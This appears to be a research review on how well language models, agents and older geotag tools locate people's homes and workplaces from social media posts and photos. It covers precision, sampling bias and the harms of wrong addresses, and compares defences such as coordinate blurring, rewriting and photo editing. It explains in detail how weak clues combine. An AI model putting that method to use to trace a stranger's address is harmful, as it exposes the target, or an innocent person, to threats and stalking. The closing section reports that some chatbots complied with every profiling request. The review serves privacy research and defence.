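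The method with the lower simple accuracy has exposed Ivo more. But the exposure score gives a wrong address the same zero as no answer, so it doesn't penalize a method for returning strangers' addresses. Like recall, the score can't replace a measure of precision.

The team compared six methods, and the table shows four of them. "Text" includes captions, hashtags, posting times and the region the platform displays.

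| Method | Simple accuracy | Exposure score, all facts | Exposure score, facts that need several posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Text and images, one post at a time | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Single agent with tools | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Argus, the team's own system | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

Argus records its guesses and the evidence for each. It looks for more evidence on the web or in the pictures, and accepts a guess only after checking it. The single agent has the same tools but no such record, so it tends to find a clue in one post but fail to connect it with a clue posted weeks later.

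Argus's advantage over the single agent is largest on facts that need clues from several posts, where it scored 0.56 against 0.39. When the team removed the record that links posts, Argus's score fell to 0.38, about the same as the single agent's. This is good evidence that models can combine clues, and that doing so takes more than having access to all of them. Some of the overall gain may come from more computation, though, because Argus made about 46 model calls per person, six times as many as the single agent.

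### What checking does to the score

Removing the checking step raised simple accuracy from 0.71 to 0.74 but lowered the exposure score from 0.55 to 0.50.

Without checks, the system makes more guesses. Many are vague, and a vague guess is often partly right, which is enough to count as correct under simple accuracy. But the system also gives some broad answers where a check would have led to more precise ones. The paper's figures imply that the average correct answer scored about 0.85 with checking and 0.77 without.

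The version with checks is therefore more dangerous when someone uses it to find a person's home, even though it gets fewer facts right. Finding the housing estate where some people live matters more for that purpose than naming the correct city for a few more people.

### The missing score for homes

None of these figures is a separate score for location. SopriBench's 28 kinds of fact include a home address but not the location of a workplace, so it can't be used to compare language models with geotags at finding workplaces.

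The closest result in the appendices covers six facts together: home address, occupation, education, income, spending power and property. Argus scored 0.56, the single agent 0.43 and the text-only method 0.20. These combined scores don't show how often each method found the home address. Argus could have missed most homes and still scored 0.56 by doing well on occupation and education.

A model could get full marks for a home address without identifying the exact home. The paper's sample profile gives the person's address as a housing estate in Hong Kong, with no block or flat number. Large estates of this kind house thousands of people. If Ivo lived on an estate with 5,000 residents, naming it would narrow the search to as many people as the three clues about the freight yard, the hill and the brick did, although those residents would all live in one place.

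The paper follows one invented person whose home Argus did trace to a residential community. A photo showed the community's name on a sign, but communities in several cities share that name, so Argus withheld its guess. Small print in a later photo included the name of a district and a notice about management fees. The district pointed to the right city, and the notice suggested that the person lived there rather than was visiting.

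Two posts together gave an answer that neither gave alone, which supports the idea that clues add up. But the decisive clue was a strong one, the name of the place, and the second post was needed only to distinguish among the few places with that name. This is much easier than identifying one building in Halvern from the freight yard, the hill and the brick.

### How closely models can place a photo

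Researchers have measured location far more precisely with photos than with posts, because a phone records each picture's coordinates, which provide the ground truth. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues set a baseline in February 2025 with *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, which found that many general-purpose models had median errors of less than 300 kilometres on Google Street View images.

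Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, included private homes in their tests. They took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, posing for more than 100 of them. Some photos showed a recognisable person in a public place, some a private home or its immediate surroundings, and some a person at a home. The team compared 13 models with 268 people who could search the internet but had little or no experience of locating photos.

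*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the photos of people at homes and on a separate set of street-view images. The table also includes results from *Not Where You Think*, which used 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world, 150 of them residential, and excluded famous landmarks.

| Photos | Who or what guessed | Median error | Share placed close to the true spot |
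|---|---|---|---|
| California, homes and public places | People without experience | 37.2 km | 6.0% within 564 m |
| California, homes and public places | GPT-5 | 4.4 km | 17.4% within 564 m |
| California, homes and public places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 km | 19.7% within 564 m |
| California, people at homes | GPT-5 | 5.8 km | 19.1% within 1 km |
| California, people at homes | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.1 km | 19.4% within 1 km |
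| Street-view images | GPT-5 | 178 km | 5.1% within 1 km |
| Street-view images | Claude Opus 4.5 | 205 km | 8.1% within 1 km |
| Worldwide, ordinary outdoor scenes | GPT-5-mini | 28.9 km | 17.0% within 1 km |
| Worldwide, ordinary outdoor scenes | Gemini 3 Flash | 9.2 km | 25.7% within 1 km |

The 564-metre distance comes from California's privacy law, which treats a location within that radius as precise. In Halvern, a circle of that size would hold about 10,000 people. GPT-5's median error on the California photos was 4.4 kilometres, and a circle with that radius would hold about 600,000. The models clearly beat untrained people, and a stranger who learned that Ivo lived within half a kilometre of a given corner would know a good deal. But an answer can count as precise under the law and still leave more people who could be Ivo than his three clues did.

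The median errors for the California photos cover only the photos that a model answered, so a model that answers rarely can seem more accurate than it would across all the photos. GPT-4o had a median error of 0.4 kilometres, by far the lowest of the 13 models in Luo and colleagues' main comparison, but it answered only 13% of the time. It placed 6.0% of all the photos within 564 metres, no better than the untrained people did.

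Luo and colleagues also express the results in bits, where each bit halves the area still to be searched. On their measure, which allows for unanswered photos, a picture gave GPT-5 about 16.3 bits and the human participants 13.1. Starting from all the land on Earth, 16.3 bits leave about 1,800 square kilometres, somewhat more than Greater London. Narrowing the search to a circle with a 50-metre radius takes about 34 bits. A typical photo therefore gives the model roughly half the bits it needs, and most of the rest are for searching within a metropolitan area.

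Photos taken at homes were harder to locate than photos taken in public places. On average, the share placed within 564 metres was 11 percentage points lower for homes with nobody recognisable in the picture than for people in public places, and about three points lower still for people at homes.

The home photos may still have been easier to locate than most that people post. Luo and colleagues composed some of them to include house numbers, licence plates and other identifying details. They also took their photos in public or semi-public places, so the pictures probably show homes mostly from the outside. *Not Where You Think* also uses only outdoor scenes, and its headline scores combine residential photos with those of streets, landscapes and people.

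These results therefore tell us little about Dessa's photo of her soup, which shows a bowl and a kitchen worktop. A worktop has very few distinctive features, and *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models struggled with scenes that had few of them, although they did best on images like those on social media.

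Newer models don't always locate photos more accurately. In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash placed 14.9% of photos within the strictest distance limit, compared with 11.1% for the later Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.3% for GPT-5.5. Adding a system that checks each guess raised Gemini 3.0 Flash's share to 16.9%. Models released since then may exceed all of these figures.

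### One strong clue or many weak ones

The photo studies also suggest which clues lead to a precise answer. *Not Where You Think* examined the reasoning behind Gemini 3 Flash's successful guesses. When the model came within one kilometre, it had used signs in 69% of cases, along with small pieces of street equipment, buildings and road features. When it got only the general region right, it had relied mostly on landscape, vegetation and climate.

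That pattern is consistent with how clues overlap. Vegetation, climate and landscape depend on one another, so a model that has recognised a dry Mediterranean hillside gains little from noticing the olive trees. A shop sign is largely independent of all three and may exist in only one street, so one photo with a legible sign could narrow the search more than a hundred photos of the same hillside.

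Wang and colleagues came closest to testing whether several photos of a place reveal more than a single photo does. They collected 50 sets of three photos and had a model combine the separate guesses for each set. In the best case, the combined guess was within one kilometre 33.3% of the time, with an average error of 5.0 kilometres. For single photos of people at homes, the guess was within one kilometre about 19% of the time, with an average error of about 20 kilometres.

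This is a substantial gain from only three pictures, but how to interpret it depends on how far apart they were taken. The paper gives the radius as 25 metres in one place and 25 kilometres in another. Photos taken within 25 metres would be different views of one spot, much like a cluster of geotags, while photos taken within 25 kilometres would have little in common beyond the city.

The researchers had also sorted the photos into sets beforehand. Someone looking through Ivo's account would first have to work out, without coordinates, which pictures were taken at his home and which at his sister's.

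### What text, images and tools each add

On SopriBench, text alone scored 0.22, two-fifths of Argus's score. Adding images raised the score by 0.11. Giving a single agent tools and letting it consider all the posts together added another 0.11, and Argus's record-keeping and checks added the last 0.11.

The equal steps are partly an artifact of the design. The planning stage put most of the clues in pictures, or divided them between pictures and words, so a text-only method could not have scored very high. For someone who posts long complaints and no photos, nearly everything a model found would come from text.

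The share due to tools is also uncertain, because the single agent differed from the method below it in two ways. A better guide is the test in which Peng and colleagues removed the part of Argus that gathers further evidence, including through web and map searches. The score dropped by 0.13, from 0.55 to 0.42. Tools therefore helped about as much as images did, but only in a system that kept track of what it was looking for.

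Photo tests show a similar limit. In *Not Where You Think*, web search raised the share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within one kilometre from 7.6% to 11.0%, but the share within 25 kilometres fell from 39.2% to 37.5%. A more methodical approach, which listed the visible clues before searching and then worked from country to street, placed 17.0% within one kilometre and 48.4% within 25. Jay and colleagues found that tools reduced the distance error by up to 30.6%. That would cut a 300-kilometre error to about 210 kilometres, which is still too large to locate a house.

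Text, photos and tools seem to help in different ways with finding a location. Text usually gives the city and can show that a place is someone's home. Photos are more likely to contain a detail that identifies the street or estate. Tools can match that detail to a place on the map if it is distinctive enough to search for.

On this evidence, weak clues from many posts do add up, but mostly to a district or an area several kilometres across. The sceptics are right that this is much less precise than what repeated coordinates reveal, but it isn't a fixed limit, since one legible sign can let a model close most of that gap. None of these studies measured how often an ordinary account contains such a sign, or how often a model then finds the right home. If Ivo's photos never show one, his remarks about the freight yard and the hill may well describe a few thousand of his neighbours just as accurately.

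## How many people the test results apply to

Nobody has measured how many ordinary accounts include a photo of a legible street sign, or dozens of posts with coordinates from the same home. Researchers can test a method only on people whose homes or names they know. Those people have usually shared more than most, so a method that finds 92% of their homes might find very few of other people's.

### How many people share coordinates

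Drakonakis and colleagues collected 290,162 Twitter users for LPAuditor, of whom 87,114 (30%) had at least one post with coordinates. The survey by Ajao and colleagues reported that under 0.5% of users switched location on. Much of that gap probably comes from how the LPAuditor team found its users. In November 2016, the team collected tweets sent from inside a box drawn around the mainland United States, then downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each author. Only tweets with location data can be placed inside such a box, so the sample excluded people who never geotag.

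Even in this group, 70% had no coordinates on the tweets the team downloaded, and another 8% had them on fewer than ten. The remaining 22%, about 64,000 people, had the ten or more that the team required for its tests. If LPAuditor found 92% of their homes, it would locate the homes of about 20% of the whole collection. If only 0.5% of all Twitter users shared coordinates, it would locate the homes of fewer than one user in 200 at the same success rate.

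Many of those coordinates were already old. In the LPAuditor collection, about 25% of tweets from before April 2015 had coordinates. The share fell to 1.35% for later tweets, once Twitter's apps stopped automatically adding coordinates to tweets labelled with a city.

More recently, *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, found coordinates on 81 of 16,472 X posts, or 0.5%. The posts all concerned homelessness in ten US cities, and people arguing about a local shelter may be warier of sharing their location than people posting about everyday life. The figure is also a share of posts, so it doesn't show how many users share coordinates. A few people who geotag everything could account for all 81 posts, and they would be the easiest to find.

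Researchers can estimate a rough location without coordinates. Karr and colleagues used several other kinds of evidence to estimate locations for about 80% of the X users in a 2025 subsample, though that figure doesn't measure how many of the locations were right.

### Who was in the LPAuditor test

The LPAuditor scores come from a small part of the collection.

| Group | Users | Share of the collection |
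|---|---|---|
| Everyone collected | 290,162 | 100% |
| At least one post with coordinates | 87,114 | 30% |
| Ten or more posts with coordinates | about 64,000 | 22% |
| Chosen for detailed study | 15,851 | 5.5% |
| Home known, so used to score homes | 2,047 | 0.7% |
| Workplace also known, so used to score workplaces | 390 | 0.13% |

The researchers found test users by searching for phrases such as "I'm home", so the test excluded anyone who never posts from home. LPAuditor would fail to find any of these people's homes, because it can only choose among places a person has posted from, but its score doesn't count these failures. The researchers acknowledge that very cautious users may be an exception. They also looked for workplaces only among people whose homes they had already identified, which excluded anyone who tweets from the office but never from home.

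To test whether the search phrases had made the task too easy, the team checked by hand 100 other users picked at random from the rest of the 15,851. They could not decide about 11 of the homes and 25 of the workplaces, so the true success rate for these 100 people was between 89% and 100% for homes and between 45% and 70% for workplaces.

These ranges include the main scores of about 92% and 56%, so the search phrases probably didn't distort the results much. The team judged none of the 100 homes wrong, which is a little odd because LPAuditor had picked the wrong home for 7% to 8% of the test users. Most of the 11 undecided cases may have been errors, because people seldom write anything that proves a place is not their home.

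All 100 people still had at least ten posts with coordinates. The check supports applying LPAuditor's scores to other people with at least that many, but not to the 78% of people in the collection who had fewer or none.

### How language-model tests chose their users

A language model can read posts by people who never share coordinates, so researchers could test it on almost anyone. However, they have again chosen people who reveal a lot.

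Staab and colleagues chose Reddit forums likely to contain personal facts, but their labellers could work out a location for fewer than half of the 520 people. GPT-4 got 200 locations right, which would have been 38% of its answers if it had named a city for everyone. It may also have been right about some of the people left out of the scoring, but the researchers had no reliable answers to compare with.

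SopriBench, the test by Peng and colleagues, records 1,393 facts about its invented users but scores only the 781 that their posts reveal. So a system's score would not change if it made up a home address for someone whose posts gave no clue to where they live.

The real accounts used as models for the invented ones were not typical either. Peng and colleagues found them by searching for tags such as "boarding pass", "payslip" and "parcel pickup code". They kept accounts with plenty of background detail and rejected those made up mostly of close-ups, so they might have rejected Dessa Orlin's.

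Most of the people Lermen and colleagues tried to identify had already made their names public. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. Only about 1% of the site's 89,000 active users in the study had done this. The academics on Reddit had their real names in their usernames, and the people discussing software careers had posted their LinkedIn addresses to get advice on their CVs. Removing these identifiers may not fully correct for this, because someone who never meant to be anonymous has probably been less careful in the rest of their posts.

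The scientists in the interview transcripts had not given their names. The team tried to identify only the 33 of 125 who had talked about their past research. The agent correctly identified nine, which is 27% of the 33 but only 7% of the 125. The team did not try the other 92, so some of them might also have been identifiable.

Another experiment by Lermen and colleagues shows how much success depends on what people share. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both the site's main film forum and smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts, then tried to match the accounts using only the person's views on films. The table gives the results at 90% precision.

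| Films discussed in both places | Users | Matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |
| All users | 9,781 | 8.5% |

If the researchers had tested only the 241 most talkative people, who made up just 2.5% of the users, recall would have been 48%. Even the overall recall of 8.5% leaves out everyone who didn't mention any of the same films in both places. The experiment concerned films rather than homes, but people almost certainly differ as much in how often they mention their street.

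Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem more carefully in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006. They picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. In ten cases, the agent proposed a name that the researchers could support with public evidence. Ko and colleagues report a count of ten rather than a rate of 25% because nobody knows how many people in the full set could be identified.

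A much larger test started from named people instead of revealing records. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues targeted 98,501 people who had taken part in public activities such as conferences and sports events. They tried to find these people's records in a sample of anonymised Google searches, and Google checked the matches. The team correctly identified 0.094% of its targets, or about 93 people. This rate can't be applied to public posts, because Google had altered the data to protect its users and many of the targets may not have been in the sample. But it shows how low a success rate can be when researchers don't choose records for the clues they contain.

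### Whether the rate of wrong guesses carries over

Lermen and colleagues accept that their tests may overstate recall, but they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for ordinary users as for the people in their tests. They say a well-calibrated method, meaning one whose confidence matches its accuracy, should abstain when someone's posts contain few clues. They conclude that when their method gives a name, the name is likely to be right in any setting.

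Results from their own agent give this argument mixed support. The agent gave a wrong name for 7% of the Hacker News users, 6% of the scientists, 3% of the people discussing software careers and 20% of the academics on Reddit. The career group fits the argument well, since the agent found far fewer of these people than of the Hacker News users but mostly abstained on the rest. The academics fit it badly. The three smaller groups had only 25 to 36 people each, so a few guesses could have changed their rates a lot.

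Even if the agent guessed wrongly at the same rate for ordinary users, the names it gave might not be reliable. On Hacker News, it named 67% of people correctly and 7% wrongly, so about nine in ten of its names were right. If it also named 7% of ordinary users wrongly but only 5% correctly, because most of them reveal much less, more than half of its names would be wrong.

### What happens to precision in a wider population

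The same problem affects addresses. Suppose someone runs a model on 1,000 accounts to find the owners' homes. Of the owners, 100 leave enough clues, and the model gives the right address for 60 and a wrong one for the other 40. The remaining 900 leave too few clues, so any address the model gives for them is almost certain to be wrong.

| People included | Answers for the 900 | Right addresses | Wrong addresses | Precision |
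|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 with enough clues | – | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All 1,000 | Always | 60 | 940 | 6% |
| All 1,000 | For 10% of them | 60 | 130 | 32% |
| All 1,000 | For 1% of them | 60 | 49 | 55% |

The model reads clues equally well in every row. A researcher who tested it only on the 100 revealing accounts would report a precision of 60%, but someone who used it on all 1,000 and always accepted its answer would be right 6% of the time. Recall would also fall from 60% to 6%, however often the model abstained on the other 900. To reach a precision of 90%, the model could give no more than six wrong addresses alongside its 60 correct ones, so it would have to abstain on nearly everyone it couldn't place correctly.

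Lermen and colleagues derive a general formula for this effect:

precision = f × r ÷ (f × r + f × w + (1 − f) × g)

Here f is the share of people who can be found. The method is right for a share r of those people and wrong for a share w, and it gives an answer for a share g of everyone else. In the table's third row, f is 0.1, r is 0.6, w is 0.4 and g is 0.1, which gives 0.06 ÷ 0.19, or 32%.

Precision falls less when the model only has to name a city, because guessing the country's largest city for everyone will sometimes be right, while a guess at a street address almost never will be.

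Lermen and colleagues used the formula to estimate how well their method would work if very few people had a match. They divided Reddit users' comment histories into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and used the method to match them. About 5,000 of the earlier parts had a match among 10,000 later ones, and another 5,000 had none. The researchers calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method could still find 9% of those people at 90% precision.

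That calculation requires an extremely low error rate. Among a million people, 100 would have a match and the method would find nine of them, so it could make only one wrong match. A test on 5,000 people without a match is far too small to measure an error rate that low. Even if the method made no mistakes in that test, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 1,700, which would mean about 600 wrong matches for every nine right ones. The researchers present their conclusion as a conjecture and note that such estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

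### Who a wrong address harms

In the third row of the table, the model produces 130 wrong addresses along with 60 right ones. The people who live at the wrong addresses may never have posted anything, so they can't protect themselves by deleting posts or turning off geotags.

Suppose a man furious about one of Dessa's posts asks an agent where she lives. The agent confuses her with Perrin Sool, another dental hygienist in Port Ellery, and gives Perrin's address with a confident explanation. Perrin then gets the threats meant for Dessa, with no idea what they are about. If the man also writes to Perrin's employer, she could lose her job over posts she didn't write. d'Entremont and colleagues note more generally that incorrect re-identification claims can cause harm, as correct ones can.

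Wrong addresses can also harm the person who wrote the posts, even when the searcher means well. If Ivo Kestrin posted that he had taken an overdose, a worried reader might use a model to find his address and send an ambulance there. If the model confidently gave the wrong address, help could reach Ivo later than if the model had declined to answer and the reader had contacted the platform.

Low precision does not reliably protect people from those who mean them harm, either. Someone who gets three possible addresses for Dessa can send a threat to all three. Drakonakis and colleagues point out that some parties don't need certainty, such as an insurance company that looks at a customer's social media when setting a premium. The company might charge more because of a few posts near a clinic.

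### A study that would settle the question

Researchers could find out how many people these methods expose by recruiting volunteers who supply their real home and work addresses. Volunteers in the Boston study of geotagged tweets labelled their own homes and workplaces. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) examined people's reactions to inferences drawn from their own conversations with chatbots. Neither study tested whether a language model could find someone's address from public posts.

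The most important step would be to invite account holders at random, before anyone looked at what they post. The sample would then include people who post rarely, never geotag or only share pictures of food. Some people would refuse, probably including many of the most cautious. The platform could provide totals for those who refused, such as how often they post and how many posts have coordinates, so researchers could estimate how much the refusals skewed the sample.

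Volunteers would give the dates when they lived and worked at each address, because a model might correctly find a home that someone has since left. They would also say if they had no workplace or worked from home. LPAuditor's main workplace test included only people with a known workplace, so it could not measure how often the program would assign a workplace to someone who had none.

The researchers would then run the methods on the same accounts several times, with different information each time.

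| What the method receives | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Coordinates and posting times | How many ordinary users LPAuditor can locate |
| Text only | How far words alone can lead |
| Text, images and posting times | What pictures and daily routines add |
| Text, images, times and place labels | What the labels still visible on X add |
| All of these and coordinates | Whether a language model improves on LPAuditor |
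| Text and images, with web search | Whether a model can find an address by first finding a name |

For each person, the method would give an answer or abstain at every level from country to street address. The researchers would count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for homes and workplaces, and include every volunteer in the totals. They could then see whether a method that names the right city for 80% of people finds the right street for 20% of them or for almost nobody. Because the same people would be tested with and without coordinates, any difference between the two sets of results would come from the coordinates.

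The study would need a large sample. If text alone led to the right address for 2% of people, a test on 100 volunteers would find about two addresses, too few to learn much from. A test on 1,000 volunteers would find about 20, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the true share was between 1.3% and 3.1%.

The volunteers' consent would not cover strangers whose addresses a method returned by mistake. A program could compare each answer with the volunteer's real address, record whether it was right and how far off it was, and delete any wrong address before any researcher saw it.

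## Whether protections for geotags also work for text

People can turn off coordinates and still post, but they can't do the same with the text of a written post. A company can protect millions of people by changing its app if coordinates are the main thing that exposes their homes, but users would have to be careful about what they write if ordinary remarks expose them too.

### Twitter's change of April 2015

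From about August 2010, Twitter's phone apps attached exact coordinates to tweets that users had labelled with a place no more precise than a city, and didn't show users that they were doing so. If Dessa Orlin had labelled a tweet from her kitchen "Port Ellery", she would have published the kitchen's location without knowing it. New versions of the apps, released on 15 April 2015 for iPhones and 20 April for Android phones, attached coordinates to a tweet only when the user chose to add them.

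The change in the apps was a natural experiment, because users went on labelling tweets with cities. In the collection by Drakonakis and colleagues, the share of all tweets with coordinates fell from about 25% to 1.35%. The drop was sharpest among tweets with only a broad label, from 99.9% to 2.85%, so very few people had wanted to share their exact position.

The researchers then ran LPAuditor on the later tweets alone.

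| Tweets used | Homes found, heavy geotaggers | Homes found, light geotaggers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 926 | 969 |
| Only those after the release | 333 (36.0%) | 239 (24.7%) |
| Only those at least four weeks after it | 68 (7.3%) | 62 (6.4%) |

Most of the fall came from people who stopped sharing coordinates altogether. From four weeks after the release, only 155 of the 1,004 heavy geotaggers and 116 of the 1,043 light ones still shared any. LPAuditor found the homes of 44% of these remaining heavy geotaggers and 53% of the light ones, compared with about 92% when it had everyone's full history, probably because they now shared fewer points.

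The later period was also shorter, with about a year and a half of tweets after the change and often several years before it, so some of the drop would have happened anyway. But 57% of heavy geotaggers and 68% of light ones sent their last tweet with coordinates from home just before the new apps came out, which is hard to explain without the change.

The new apps left the coordinates on tweets from before the change in place, and outside software could still download them. About 93% of the people LPAuditor located could be found only because of these old coordinates. Twitter let users delete their location data but warned that copies might survive elsewhere. The researchers asked Twitter to delete the old coordinates itself.

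In June 2019, Twitter removed the option to tag tweets with a precise location, except for photos taken with the app's own camera, saying that most people didn't use it. X still offers place labels, and its phone app may still attach coordinates. Instagram users can also label a post with a place. In August 2025, Instagram added a map on which people who opt in can share their latest location with friends they choose.

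### Blurring coordinates

Services that need some location data can make it less precise. Suppose an app moves each of Dessa's posts to the nearest point on a grid with points one kilometre apart. All 90 posts from her home would then show the same point, up to 700 metres from her door, and further posts from home would not help anyone locate it more precisely. A program like LPAuditor would return a stranger's address at that point.

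Random errors protect her less well if the app draws a new one for every post. Averaging 90 posts would reduce errors of about 500 metres to about 50 metres. The app therefore has to use the same error each time she posts from the same place. A grid also protects her less well if her home is on the line between two squares, because her posts may fall in both and suggest that she lives near the line.

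Some fitness apps, such as Strava, let users hide the parts of their routes inside a zone around the home. If the zone is a circle centred on the house, the visible routes can outline the circle and reveal the house's location. Designers can reduce this risk by moving its centre away from the house. The workplace also stays visible unless the user adds a second zone around it.

Blurring a geotag can hide an address but still reveal the neighbourhood, and only three dental hygienists live in Dessa's neighbourhood. Blurring also changes only the coordinates. *Not Where You Think* points out that the classic methods of this kind do nothing about clues inside a picture. They also do nothing about clues in a sentence.

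### Masking words and rewriting them

The nearest equivalent for text is software that masks names, places, dates and organisations. In the 2023 Reddit test, GPT-4 could still infer more than half of the locations after such masking. Masking worked best on facts that people had stated openly. For five attributes, including location, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 41 percentage points on the easiest labels but by only 14 on those that took some thought. The software can mask place names such as "Melbourne", but it isn't designed to mask indirect clues such as "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with the city.

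In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), the same team used language models to rewrite the comments. One model guesses personal facts from a comment and explains its guesses. A second model rewrites the passages that revealed those facts, and the two repeat the process on the new version. Dessa's "Three full trams went past before I could get home from the clinic" might become "It took me ages to get home from work". The table gives the share of locations that GPT-4 could still infer.

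| Level of the correct answer | Masking tool | One round of rewriting | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 59.2% | 61.8% | 46.1% |
| State | 14.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| City | 24.6% | 6.8% | 1.3% |

Rewriting therefore hid the city almost completely but the country much less well. For someone worried about a stalker, hiding the city matters more. Judging from the percentages, the test probably had only 70 to 80 city labels, so 1.3% is probably a single correct guess. GPT-4 also did both the rewriting and the final guessing, and a different model might notice clues that GPT-4 overlooks.

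The team asked 50 people to judge the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the rewritten texts 0.73 for keeping the original meaning and 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.47 and 0.38 for the masked ones. The score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) compared several ways of rewriting SynthPAI's invented Reddit comments. They used a newer model, GLM-5, both to guess the personal facts and to judge how much of the meaning survived. These are their results for 500 comments with mostly indirect clues.

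| Method | Locations still inferred | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 1.00 |
| Masking tool | 79.6% | 0.90 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 76.1% | 0.89 |
| Repeated rewriting by Qwen3 | 22.7% | 0.81 |
| Repeated rewriting by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.9% | 0.72 |
| Repeated rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.7% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best overall balance | 21.2% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private version | 20.9% | 0.36 |

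Qwen3 hid locations nearly as well as the other models and kept the most meaning. The heavier rewriting mostly hid other facts, since all these methods aimed to conceal eight attributes at once, including age and education. Someone who only wants to hide where they live may not need to lose so much meaning. No method brought location accuracy below about 20% on these comments, though Qwen3, Gemini and Claude all brought it below 10% on an easier set.

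GRASP has the practical advantage of running on the user's own device. The other rewriting methods in the table use large models, which usually means sending the private text to a company first. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that a small local model can ruin a text by rewriting it repeatedly. GRASP's small model was trained specifically for the task, with a penalty for rewrites that lost too much of the original, but its scores of 0.48 and 0.36 suggest that the problem remains.

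Turning off coordinates removes them from every later post without changing what the person says. Even a good rewriting tool has to succeed on each post, because a model can use any remark the tool misses, such as one about the night ferry. These tests don't show what happens when somebody publishes hundreds of posts. Rewriting also takes out local detail that may be the point of the post, as in Dessa's complaints about the trams, which her neighbours enjoy because they wait for the same ones.

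### Text that an agent can search for

An agent with web search can use details that reveal little by themselves, such as an unusual project at work. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested protection against such agents on 53 real interviews from the set Anthropic published. They chose these 53 because an agent had already traced each one to a person or a small group.

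Agents running on three models still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53 people after a standard masking tool had processed the interviews. They identified 10 to 12 after the earlier method of repeated rewriting. Li and colleagues' own method uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the speaker, then replaces those passages with vaguer wording. After this method, the agents identified between zero and seven people, depending on the agent and the version of the method.

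The researchers measured the loss of useful information by pairing facts about each speaker with things the speaker had said, such as a profession with an opinion about AI. Between 72% and 76% of these pairs survived. That loss may be acceptable to a researcher publishing interviews, who can process everything before release. But a person who has posted for years can't change the copies that other people have already saved.

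In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) studied the same problem with invented interviews based on real people, so they knew the correct name for each one. They tested 12 combinations of models and settings on 143 interviews in which at least one combination had already identified the speaker. Masking names lowered average accuracy only from 75% to 62%, and in 85% of the interviews at least one combination still identified the speaker.

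Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better and brought the average down to 34%. But some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the right name. False details can also harm other people. If Dessa pretends to live in the next town, an agent might settle on a dental hygienist who actually lives there. Wen and Li argue more generally that leading an agent to an unrelated person shifts the harm to that person instead of removing it.

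Both studies measured whether agents found names rather than homes, so they are mainly relevant to the view that identification comes first. They suggest that careful rewriting can make identification much harder, but that masking names usually can't.

### Changing the clues in a photo

*Not Where You Think*, published in October 2026, tests a protection for photographs called GeoShift. GeoShift keeps the broad features of a scene, such as the climate and the type of street. It picks a distant place that looks similar and alters a few small details to suggest the photo was taken there. In the paper's example, GeoShift makes a photo of a ship in San Diego look as if it was taken in Sydney by changing some lettering and the flag and adding a faint caption with a false place and date.

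The researchers compared GeoShift with simpler protections by asking GPT-5-mini to locate the photos.

| Protection | Placed within 1 km | Placed within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Adding a false caption | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing revealing details | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Asking an image generator to change the place | 9.5% | 33.9% |
| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

Removing the revealing details helped at street level but hardly at all at city level, because the rest of the picture still suggested the same city. Masking names in text has the same weakness. GeoShift also worked against a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, which placed 3.8% of photos within one kilometre of their true location, down from 25.7%. That share rose to 9.0% when the researchers counted a photo as located if any of three guesses was that close.

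Editing each photo cost about six cents and took 36 seconds. A version that planned the changes with a model on the user's computer cost half as much but protected less well: Gemini's guesses were still within one kilometre of the true location for 9.3% of photos. That version also still sent the photos to an online service for editing.

In about two-thirds of GeoShift's failures, the guessing model had noticed that the clues didn't fit together. Several photos of one place could make such conflicts easier to spot. If GeoShift moved one picture of Dessa's street to Lisbon and another to Cape Town, anyone who compared them would know something was wrong. The researchers suggest giving all photos of a place the same false location, but leave this for later work.

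Altering a photo also makes it inaccurate. That may not matter for a picture of a street corner, but it would for one that documents an accident or advertises a flat to let. The paper mentions a milder option, a program that only warns people when a post contains revealing details and lets them decide whether to share it.

### Whether chatbots refuse

People can protect only what they publish themselves, so what AI companies allow their models to do also matters. A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* forbids customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. That rule seems to cover working out a stranger's address from posts.

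Models have not always followed such rules. In the 2023 Reddit test, Google's models refused 10.7% of requests, Anthropic's 2.8% and Meta's none. Many of Google's refusals may have been due more to sensitive subjects in the comments, such as domestic violence, than to privacy. When Chen and colleagues later asked chatbots to profile named people, most chatbots with web search refused no requests, while the research agent in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all of them.

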